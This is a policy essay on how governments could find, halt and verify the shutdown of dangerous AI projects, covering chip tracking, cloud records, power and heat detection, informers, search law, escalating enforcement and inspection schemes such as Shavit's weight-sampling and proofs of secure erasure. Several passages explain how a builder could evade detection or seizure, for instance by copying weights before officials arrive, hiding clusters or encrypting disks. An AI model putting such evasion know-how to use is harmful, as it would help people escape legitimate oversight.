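A location check tests whether a chip is where its owner claims. The owner can sign a statement, inspectors can visit, or the chip can answer a signal over the internet. For a signal check, a computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the number being sent is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This is precise enough to suggest that a chip has left the country it was sold to, but not to identify the building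 it is in.

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location or inventory checks on advanced chips sent abroad. In early December 2026 congressional leaders cleared the act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

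Infeasibility is now a weak objection to chip tracking, which the chip industry's trade association had called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that NVIDIA representatives told Representative Bill Foster the company could do it, though never in writing. At the end of November NVIDIA announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software.

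How well the checks work will depend on which kind the department chooses. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March accepted periodic audits as an alternative to signals. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips before they arrive, so surprise visits would be better. The Act also covers only chips sent abroad, so none of the checks would reveal anything about a hobbyist in Ohio or a data centre in Texas.

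### Customers of cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips, so a cloud company may know about a project before any official does. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and colleagues, proposes that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries that keep records, verify what customers are doing and help enforce the rules. Verification has three parts:

- Identity checks establish who the customer is and who owns it.
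- Workload classification uses signs such as power use and network traffic to tell whether the chips are training a model, running one or doing something else.
- Compute accounting adds up how much computing the customer has used.

A cloud company can use its bills to calculate how much computation a customer has used, without reading the customer's data. For example, a customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, that comes to about 10^24 FLOP. But if a customer uses several providers, each one's bills cover only part of the total, so somebody has to combine the records.

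The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November 2026 makes some customer checks compulsory. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across linked data centres. An H100 has 15,824 units, so the threshold is about 758 H100s, enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about four months.

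Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that if the data centre refuses to provide the information, the Commerce Department presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. That presumption is useful because it discourages suppliers from staying ignorant. Some host countries are collecting information too. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia will make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

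The November rule doesn't cover an American who rents chips in the United States for an American project. In principle, a cloud company could identify a customer who rents even a single chip. But an order for sixteen chips is ordinary and wouldn't suggest danger.

### Electricity and heat

An H100 chip draws 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that, to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. With that overhead, 16 chips draw about 22 kilowatts and 10,000 draw about 14 megawatts. Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which has to leave the building.

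An average American home uses about 1.2 kilowatts, so the hobbyist's cluster uses as much electricity as 18 homes. That would stand out on a residential street but not among restaurants and workshops. A cluster of 10,000 chips uses as much as nearly 12,000 homes or a large factory. It needs a large grid connection, so the electricity company usually learns of it long before the chips arrive. Someone who runs an adapted open-weight model on one gaming card uses less power than an electric heater.

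Analysts identify data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 chips, the equipment resembles what hospitals and hotels have on their roofs. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods, so 10 megawatts is only a rough threshold.

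Data centres become hard to distinguish from other businesses in electricity records at about the same size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to visit. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much. The European Union already makes most data centres report their energy use if their computing equipment can draw 500 kilowatts or more, enough to run roughly 400 H100s. These reports give officials a list to check against, but the operators of a secret project would not file one.

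All of this is harder if a developer deliberately hides the project. Sastry and colleagues note that a data centre could be underground or inside another industrial site. Spreading a project over many sites also leaves less evidence at each one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that officials could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the largest such sites would be difficult to conceal.

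### A line at sixteen chips

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require every cluster larger than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility, so officials would have to find clusters far smaller than satellites can see. This rule is meant to enforce the treaty's limits on training. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22, and cap further training of existing models at 10^23. Other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison start regulating at about 100 or 1,000 H100s.

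MIRI chose sixteen partly to spare ordinary people, since sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and few individuals own that many. A smaller limit would also be even harder to enforce. The table combines estimates from the draft with the power each cluster would use:

| H100s | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Do satellites help? | When officials would register it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 3 hours | Yes | Day 1 |
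| 10,000 | 14 MW | 28 hours | Yes | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days | Somewhat | Day 10 |
| 100 | 140 kW | 4 months | No | Day 100 |
| 16 | 22 kW | 2 years | No | Year 2 |
| 1 | 1.4 kW | 32 years | No | Never |

The training times assume fast, low-precision arithmetic and efficient use of the chips. At the slower speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second, sixteen chips would need five years. To find clusters of 16 to 100 chips, MIRI relies mainly on compulsory reporting, payments to owners who hand in chips, undercover police work and monitoring of the black market. The treaty text sets a 120-day deadline for countries to find every cluster above the limit, but the appendix has a more believable estimate, that finding the smallest will take until the second year.

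The thresholds also don't cover the most likely danger from a hobbyist, which is that they make an open-weight model better at hacking. Fine-tuning Covenant-72B to follow instructions took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below all three limits. Someone who used the same amount of computing to improve a model's hacking wouldn't have to tell anyone.

This kind of detection can find projects that train from scratch for only a limited time. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 100 in a little over four years and 16 in just under six. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect finding hidden clusters to become impractical before tracking new chips or monitoring known sites does.

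### Staff and informers

People can reveal a project that no instrument would detect. Suppose everyone who knows about a secret project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it each year. If three people know, the chance that somebody reports it in a year is about 3%. If 200 know, it is about 87%. Suppliers, electricians and former employees may also know about a company's project, while a hobbyist may have told nobody.

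California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informers 10 to 30% of the fines collected for illegal chip exports and protect them from retaliation. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, officials would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill, which still needed House approval, would encourage people to report smuggling, but someone who reported a dangerous project built with legally bought chips would get nothing under it.

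The fear of informers can also slow a project down. *Snowdenizing UFAI*, whose title refers to "unfriendly" AI, suggests that researchers pledge to expose unsafe projects. Managers would then trust their staff less and take longer to hire. One commenter objected that a government would recruit people who hadn't signed, leaving fewer staff who cared about safety. Another guessed that the roughly 5 million Americans with high security clearances had leaked for ethical reasons only 10 or 20 times in two decades. Most of those people probably had nothing worth leaking, but if the guess is close, 1% a year may be far too high for a carefully guarded project.

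Hobbyists sometimes reveal themselves, as Connor Leahy did when he announced his copy of GPT-2. A hobbyist who wants recognition may boast online, and one who needs help has to ask somebody. Rewards for reporting neighbours would probably produce many false accusations, since few people can tell whether a noisy computer next door is running a dangerous AI.

### What the AI does

Effects such as a new kind of cyber attack may reveal a project of any size. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the break-in of July 2026 before OpenAI did. A company that hosts a model can also monitor how customers use it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model this way when it runs on a private machine.

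This is the only method that could reveal someone working alone on one computer, but it often works only after the damage has begun. Investigators must also trace the attack to its source, which may be a stolen machine in another country. Detecting a model that acts slowly or steals quietly could take months.

### What officials may search

American law protects homes much more than industrial sites. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, so police usually need a warrant to search a home, which requires showing a judge probable cause, meaning specific reasons to expect evidence of a crime. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court let the Environmental Protection Agency photograph a chemical plant from an aircraft without a warrant. Officials could presumably look for data centres the same way. The Court has also upheld warrantless inspections of mines and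 gun dealers, so Congress could probably make inspections a condition of running a large data centre.

*Kyllo v. United States* (2001) is much closer to the hobbyist's case. Federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under lamps in his home. They pointed a heat camera at the house from the street and found part of it unusually warm. They used the image, along with informers' tips and his electricity bills, to get a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that using the camera was itself a search and required a warrant. A cluster that produces 22 kilowatts of heat might be easy to see with such a camera, but police would need enough evidence for a warrant before using one.

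Searching household smart-meter readings for AI clusters would be much harder to defend in court than collecting them to run an electricity network. In 2018 a federal appeal court considered the meters that Naperville, Illinois, read every 15 minutes. It held that collecting the readings was a search, because they reveal what people do at home, but that the search was reasonable because the city was running its network and not looking for criminals. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or gave police easy access to them.

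Records that a business holds have less protection. Police can probably get a chip seller's invoices or a cloud company's billing records with a subpoena, which doesn't require probable cause, because the Supreme Court has allowed them to get bank records without a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court ruled that police needed a warrant to get 127 days of a man's phone-location records, even though the records belonged to phone companies. But it left the earlier decisions on bank records in place.

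Even if the law let officials examine every household's electricity use, they would find mostly innocent people. Suppose one in 10,000 of America's roughly 130 million homes draws 20 kilowatts day and night for a harmless reason, such as mining cryptocurrency. A search for homes using that much power would flag all 13,000 of them. If it also flagged ten homes with dangerous clusters, fewer than one flagged home in 1,000 would contain one, so no judge should issue a warrant on that evidence alone.

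### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been good or mixed, but he thinks the urn may also contain a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. One of his examples is a nuclear weapon that anyone could build in a kitchen from common materials. Out of billions of people, some would use one to destroy a city, and punishing them afterwards would not undo the damage.

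His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If technology keeps advancing, somebody may discover a way for individuals or small groups to cause mass destruction.
2. Among billions of people, a few will want to use it.
3. Nobody can reliably prevent the discovery or change the motives of every such person.
4. Civilisation would then survive only if governments could stop nearly every attempt beforehand, which would require watching nearly everyone.

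Bostrom imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that sends encrypted recordings to computers. If the computers detect something suspicious, a human officer looks at the recording and decides what to do. Bostrom calculated that if this cost $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output. He does not recommend building it now, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could abuse it, but he claims that a world with a black ball of this kind might have no better option.

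The argument is valid for a technology like the kitchen bomb, but hobbyists' AI probably isn't one. A city can't defend itself against the bomb, whereas software companies can repair the flaws an AI finds, often with an AI's help. MIRI's draft replies that attackers may be ahead for a time, and that some dangers, such as biological weapons, may be too hard to defend against. If an AI on a home computer could guide a novice through making a deadly virus, it would be much more like the kitchen bomb. But making the virus also takes materials and laboratory work, which officials can control without watching everyone's computer.

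Surveillance thorough enough to find every undeclared project might itself be a catastrophe. A government that could observe every conversation could find all its opponents, and a future dictator would inherit the system. Cameras would not be enough, since they show a person typing but not what his model is learning, so officials would also have to inspect the software on every computer. The system would have to cover every country, because a project hidden in one could harm the rest.

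MIRI, which fears that superhuman AI would kill everyone, does not propose monitoring consumer computers. Its draft says "it is certainly not morally desirable to do so". MIRI would instead restrict research into better algorithms, so that dangerous training never becomes possible on such computers. This would seriously limit scientific freedom, but mainly for the thousands or tens of thousands of people MIRI thinks can do this research, rather than for everyone with a computer.

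### Is finding every hobbyist worth the price?

A government could use satellite images, grid connections and sales records to find nearly all the large sites that companies run, without entering anyone's home. It should not search for hobbyists at present. That search would take away everyone's privacy from the first day, whether or not it succeeded, and it would have to be almost perfect to prevent a disaster that any one hobbyist could cause. If officials had a 90% chance of finding each of ten dangerous projects, there would still be a 65% chance that they missed at least one.

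Officials can also test a company's model before hobbyists can download it, which is better than searching people's houses. They could add modest measures, such as registering sales of data-centre chips, rewarding people who report dangerous projects, and getting a warrant when there is evidence against a particular person. These would miss some hobbyists, including a careful one who worked alone and had found a new method.

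That risk would be unacceptable if someone with a single home computer could kill millions of people and nobody could prepare a defence. In that case a government should first try to restrict the chips, materials or models that made the attack possible, which would intrude less on people who have done nothing wrong. Bostrom's surveillance would be worth considering only if those controls all failed, the surveillance would work, and voters could still end it.

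## How could a government enforce the demand and check that it was obeyed?

If officials have found a project and have the legal power to stop it, but its builder refuses to comply, they can steadily increase the pressure and eventually seize the machines and arrest people. A company can't hide and has a lot to lose, so it will often give in early. A hobbyist is easier to overpower, but a warning gives him time to copy the model, so officials may have to start with a search.

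### From an order to an arrest

A government would normally begin enforcement against a company with an order. In June 2026, an order was enough to make Anthropic switch off two models. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* reports that officials learned of a jailbreak and demanded that the company withdraw Fable 5, though it is unclear how precisely they explained their concern. thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude* reports that the order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, apparently after Amazon had found the jailbreak.

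An order has to cover every version of a model. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes Mythos 5 as Fable 5 without the strict safeguards on biology and hacking. An order against Fable 5 alone would have left Mythos 5 running, which may be why the government named both.

An order alone achieves much less against a hobbyist. He has no customers who would notice that the model was still running, so he can say he has switched it off when he hasn't.

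The government could next impose fines. In 2008 the US government threatened Yahoo with a fine of $250,000 a day for refusing to hand over users' data, and Yahoo gave in. A leading AI company could treat that as a minor cost. Even $1 million a day, the minimum in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, is less than 1% of what Anthropic has reportedly committed to spend on computing. A fine on such a company would have to grow over time or be a share of its revenue. One day's fine might exceed everything a hobbyist owns, in which case further fines would put no more pressure on him.

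If fines fail, the government can ask a judge for an injunction, a court order whose violation is contempt of court. The judge can then fine the company or jail the people responsible until they comply. In the United States, an injunction also binds employees and business partners who know about it and help break it. This may be its greatest effect on a company, because every engineer who keeps training the model risks jail. A hobbyist has no employees who might quit for fear of jail. A judge can jail him too, but that would not stop a program he left running at home.

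A company that rents its computers can lose access to them quickly. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler after about a day's notice, and Parler took about five weeks to return. Governments could also restrict the supply of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only developers who accept oversight should be allowed to accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run.

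But chips that a company already owns keep working. If the computing used in leading training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, a company that couldn't add chips would have 20% of the computing it needed to keep up after one year and 4% after two. That would slowly ruin the company, but it could still use the models it had already trained. A hobbyist with sixteen chips of his own can run a model without a cloud company, and without an internet connection once he has downloaded it.

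Officials may therefore have to seize the machines. They could take the hobbyist's two servers away in a van. A data centre with 10,000 H100s holds about 1,250 servers, which officials could switch off and leave in place if they also controlled the backup generators.

The government would have to reach the owner before he copies the model, which could be difficult. Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, he would need about 25 hours to send a friend a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. A model with 32 billion weights, small enough to run on a gaming card, would take 71 minutes. If he has adapted an open-weight model, he may need to save only his changes, which can take up less than 1% of the space and upload in under a minute. A letter giving him a week to comply could therefore give him time to send a copy elsewhere.

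Arresting a hobbyist who works alone may end the project. At a company, someone else can take over an arrested executive's job, so arrest is more useful as a threat. Prosecutors need a crime to charge, but wilfully defying a court order can be one even if building the model was legal.

### When the weights are encrypted

Police who seize a hobbyist's computer may find its disk encrypted with a password only he knows. The Fifth Amendment says nobody can be forced to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. American judges often compare a password to the combination of a safe. Police may take a strongbox key from a suspect's pocket, but making him tell them a combination forces him to reveal something he knows.

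The government usually relies on the "foregone conclusion" doctrine, under which someone who supplies a password reveals nothing new if officials can already prove that he knows it. The highest courts of Massachusetts and New Jersey have accepted versions of this argument, while those of Pennsylvania and Indiana have rejected it. The US Supreme Court has not settled the question.

Even if a court orders a suspect to unlock a disk, the disk may stay locked. A former Philadelphia police officer spent more than four years in jail for contempt because he did not unlock two hard drives, which he said he was unable to do. In 2020 a federal appeal court ordered his release, ruling that the law allowed at most 18 months. A hobbyist who thinks his model will change the world might well accept 18 months in jail rather than give it up.

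A government that wants to stop a project more than it wants a conviction would do better to promise the person who holds the password that it won't use anything he reveals, or any evidence it leads to, to prosecute him. He can then no longer refuse on the ground that he would incriminate himself. The government gives up part of its criminal case but can find and delete the model. The promise doesn't help if he has really forgotten the password or has hidden a second encrypted area behind a different password.

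Companies have no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. An employee who looks after a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate him. The same rule applies to small partnerships, so hobbyists who set up a formal business may lose protection for its files. Britain is stricter with individuals than the United States is. Someone who refuses to hand over an encryption key after a lawful notice can go to prison for two years, or five in a national-security case.

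Investigators can sometimes avoid the problem by seizing a computer while its owner is logged in. FBI agents did this in October 2013, when they distracted Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road, in a San Francisco library and grabbed his laptop.

### Copies, staff and foreign countries

In July 2013, British intelligence officials watched staff of the *Guardian* newspaper destroy computers that held files leaked by Edward Snowden. Both sides knew that copies of the files existed abroad, so the destruction did almost nothing to keep their contents secret. Seizing an AI project could be just as ineffective if copies of the model existed elsewhere.

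A government would also struggle to make the staff work. American courts can forbid an engineer to train a model, but they generally won't order anyone to do a job. When a judge ordered Apple in 2016 to write software that would help the FBI open a dead gunman's phone, Apple employees told the *New York Times* that some engineers might refuse or resign. The FBI found another way into the phone before the engineers had to decide.

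An order like the one in June can also shut out people who would have helped. Barring foreign nationals from frontier models denies access to most of the American laboratories' own engineers, according to an article in Lawfare.

All of this is harder across borders. A judge can order an American company to bring back files from its servers abroad and punish it if it doesn't, but a hobbyist who has left the country with his model's weights has less reason to obey. Extradition treaties usually require that the act be a crime in both countries, and most countries have no law against training a dangerous model.

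### Tyler Cowen's list

The American economist Tyler Cowen argued in June 2026 that the government's own interests limit what it can do to AI companies. He wrote Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium* (2026) in response to the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and gave these constraints:

- The government needs the main companies to stay in business, and it wants their share sales to go reasonably well. The order made it harder for them to recruit foreigners and win foreign customers.
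- It wants to use access to American models as a source of influence abroad, so it has to let some foreigners in, and it can't easily control what they do with that access.
- It needs to stay ahead of China.
- Its restrictions have to be enforceable. A rule that only citizens may use a model fails this test, because people can fake citizenship or hire an American to act for them.
- It cannot nationalize the companies and then run them effectively.
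- Chinese and other open models keep improving, even if they are well behind.

Cowen guessed that the government would strengthen some of its own systems and then allow the model back, perhaps with extra safeguards. Access did return within weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic was working with the government, Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared framework for rating the risk a jailbreak poses. Cowen expected the same crisis to recur, with both the companies and the government weaker each time. Such a framework might prevent some of these crises, because the two sides would have less to argue about in the first hours.

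Several of his constraints are about what the government wants rather than what it can do. An administration that cares about share prices and competition with China will hesitate to shut down a company over a narrow jailbreak, but it would hesitate much less if the model were attacking hospitals. But his points about fake citizenship and open models would still hold in an emergency.

Andrew Curran, who comments on AI online, replied that automated research would remove the need for staff. If he is right, resignations would no longer stop officials from running a laboratory they had seized. But officials who seized a project because they thought its AI was dangerous would then depend on that AI to run it, and they would still need people who could tell when its research had gone wrong. Automation would also help an owner resist, since he would need fewer employees who might report him or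 refuse to help.

### Making it worthwhile to comply

Since force can't guarantee that a builder gives up every copy, a government has good reason to make cooperation attractive. In 1996 and 1997 Australia combined a ban on many rifles and shotguns with an amnesty and fair payment, and owners handed in about 650,000 guns. A similar offer to hobbyists would be cheap, since paying double the 2025 price of sixteen H100s would cost about $1 million.

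The government should base the payment on the price of the machines, because paying more for a more dangerous model would reward people for building one. A company is harder to pay. The government is unlikely to buy out a company like Anthropic, but it could compensate the company for a few weeks' lost sales or release it from a contract it could no longer fulfil.

An amnesty works best when people have something to confess and a deadline for confessing it. The US Justice Department lets the first member of a price-fixing cartel to come forward escape prosecution, which gives each member a reason to hurry. The same offer could break up a small group hiding a project, because none of them could be sure the others would keep quiet. An amnesty should cover failing to register or report a model, but not attacks already carried out with it. It could also lapse if investigators later found an undeclared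 copy.

Some builders care more about the work than the money. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid tens of thousands of former weapons scientists to do civilian research, partly so that they wouldn't sell their skills to other governments. A hobbyist with a new training method might accept a job in a public laboratory on similar terms. The government would keep access to his knowledge, but the laboratory would also acquire any dangerous knowledge he had. For a company's engineers, a written right to resign and explain why might matter more than a higher salary.

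### Checking that training has stopped

It is fairly easy to check on a builder who has agreed to a complete halt. Inspectors can switch off the machines, seal them and return unannounced to check the seals. They can inspect a hobbyist's sixteen chips in an afternoon. But most companies will want to keep their data centres open for other work, so inspectors have to check whether any chips are secretly training the forbidden model.

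Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to do this:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip briefly freezes it and saves the part of the model's weights in its memory. The software also stores a digital fingerprint of those weights. Because the moments are random, the owner cannot swap in harmless weights beforehand.
2. The company keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
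3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a complete list. They check the serial numbers, read the stored fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each fingerprint, the company must supply a transcript that would have produced those weights. Inspectors test whether it is genuine and whether the run broke the rules.

Sampling makes this practical. Suppose 1% of a company's chips hold evidence of a forbidden run. The chance that 300 randomly chosen chips are all clean is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors who check 300 have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that isn't. The number they need to check is nearly the same whether the company has 30,000 chips or a million. If only 0.1% of the chips held evidence, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance of finding it.

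A chip that took part in the run may not have saved anything. In Shavit's example, each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, so it has about a 95% chance of saving them at least once in 30 days. Allowing for chips that saved nothing raises the sample from 300 to about 314.

Big training runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips. Shavit calculates that for an owner with 100,000 chips, a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3 (2020) would take about 24,300 inspections a year. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would take 771. He estimates that catching a run of that size anywhere in the world, among 10 million chips three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2021.

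Nobody can run the scheme today. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and the software can't easily tell AI training from climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Checking a transcript is also difficult. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, and even an honest repeat would probably not produce exactly the same weights. Shavit's guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the legal limit, because a saved copy proves nothing until the run has passed the limit.

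Sampling also fails if the company has left chips off the list, so it depends on the registries and searches that governments would use to find undeclared projects. Shavit leaves out consumer devices because he thinks policing people's personal computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds", so the scheme would not cover a hobbyist who promised to stop and then bought a gaming card.

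### Checking how a declared model is used

A government might let a company keep running a model on condition that it blocks certain users or never adapts the model for hacking. Inspectors then have to establish that the company ran the model it declared, and that this model and its uses meet the conditions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own.

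| Layer | How it works | What is missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip runs only approved system software and logs its work | Thoroughly vetted designs that chipmakers adopt |
| Network taps | A device copies the data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | Suitable taps, and a way to show that the chips did nothing else |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much computing took place | Good estimates of the power each task needs; tests that catch faked records |
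| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
| Intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Hard for anyone else to check |

Inspectors can use the sensors to check the jobs a company declares. If they estimate from the power readings that a site did 100 units of computing and the declared jobs account for 90, the company has to explain the other 10. Inspectors can also repeat a random sample of the declared jobs on a separate cluster that both sides trust and compare the results.

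Companies will resist if inspection means showing officials their weights. Baker and colleagues suggest Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets a tester run an agreed program on the model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The program might return only "pass" or "fail". AISI has piloted Confidential Computing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. However, Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions.

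A company that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest part of the system. If inspectors have a 95% chance of noticing a false report about a known data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, the company will hide one, and its risk of being caught will be about 30%. Money spent on better power meters would be wasted. Baker and colleagues think governments would need relatively little preparation to use the layers that rely on people, but expect cheats to get around the technical layers until researchers solve the problems in the table.

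Technical checks can also be misused, because a feature that reports on a chip might let whoever controls it switch the chip off and shut down a rival's business. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Their methods are meant for projects that run thousands of chips for months, so they are almost no use against a hobbyist.

A simpler way to watch a company is to use embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work on its premises and can talk to staff and read internal records, much like the inspectors Hibbard wanted to station in design teams. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack came close to this in 2026, but evaluators doing routine oversight would need to stay for months rather than days, choose which records to read, and be free to tell the government what they found.

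Even permanent inspectors can miss a lot. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made in London, although American regulators had dozens of examiners working inside the bank. AI inspectors would depend on the company even more than bank examiners do, because few outsiders understand its systems and many of those who do may hope to work there.

### Checking that nothing was kept back

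In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament that the country had secretly built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart. IAEA inspectors then had to check whether it had built only six. They compared the declared uranium with years of operating records from the enrichment plant, interviewed people who had worked on the bombs and examined what was left of the equipment. They found no sign that South Africa was hiding anything, though they could not rule it out.

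The records were so valuable because the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant should match the amount in its product and waste. A tonne of natural uranium contains about 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235, the kind used in bombs. If the waste contains 3 kilograms, the enriched product should contain 4.1. If the government can show inspectors only 3.6, half a kilogram is missing. Real measurements are less exact, but removing enough uranium for a bomb would usually leave a gap in the accounts.

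The hardest thing to check is that a builder kept nothing back, because copying a model leaves the original in place. Inspectors can add up a company's computing and work out which models it trained, but not how many copies of each exist. Shavit acknowledges that once somebody has trained a forbidden model, people can copy its weights undetectably.

Computer scientists have found ways to verify that a particular device's memory has been erased. In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described a "proof of secure erasure". The inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory, then requests a response that the device can compute only if it has stored all of that data. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that responds correctly has no room for anything else.

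Suppose a hobbyist hides an 80-gigabyte model on a 4-terabyte disk that is supposed to be full of random data. The model takes up 2% of the disk, so he has to delete 2% of the data. If the inspector asks for 300 randomly chosen pieces, the chance that the hobbyist still has them all is 0.98^300, or about 0.2%. The inspector must cut the disk off from every other machine during the test, or the hobbyist could fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere. The test could also miss a model stored in the space that modern drives reserve, which the computer can't normally reach and which is often several per cent of the drive, enough to hold the model. Shredding the drive is cheaper and more certain than testing it.

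Neither the proof nor the shredder rules out a copy on a memory stick in a drawer. A company has more places to hide a copy than a hobbyist, including backups, cloud accounts and employees' laptops, but it also has records and witnesses. If independent logs confirm that the machines holding the weights can send out only a few gigabytes a day, inspectors can be fairly sure that nobody sent a 671-gigabyte model over the network the week before they arrived. The company has to install those limits long before any dispute. The hobbyist probably has no logs or colleagues, so inspectors have to rely mainly on what he tells them and what they find in his house.

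A builder who destroys everything without a witness may be unable to prove it later. Iraq destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and kept poor records, and it never convinced the United States that they were gone. A builder who wants to be believed should delete the weights in front of an inspector and keep the training records. If those records would help somebody rebuild the model, an agency could hold them encrypted instead.

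Officials can make a hidden copy less useful even if they can't find it. They can watch for attacks that resemble what the model did in tests, limit the builder's chip purchases for a few years, and visit him without warning. Limiting chips would hinder a company trying to serve a secret model to millions of people, but a hobbyist may need only one gaming card to run it. If a single surviving copy could do great harm, the government should start preparing defences on the day it takes the machines, even if inspectors find nothing.
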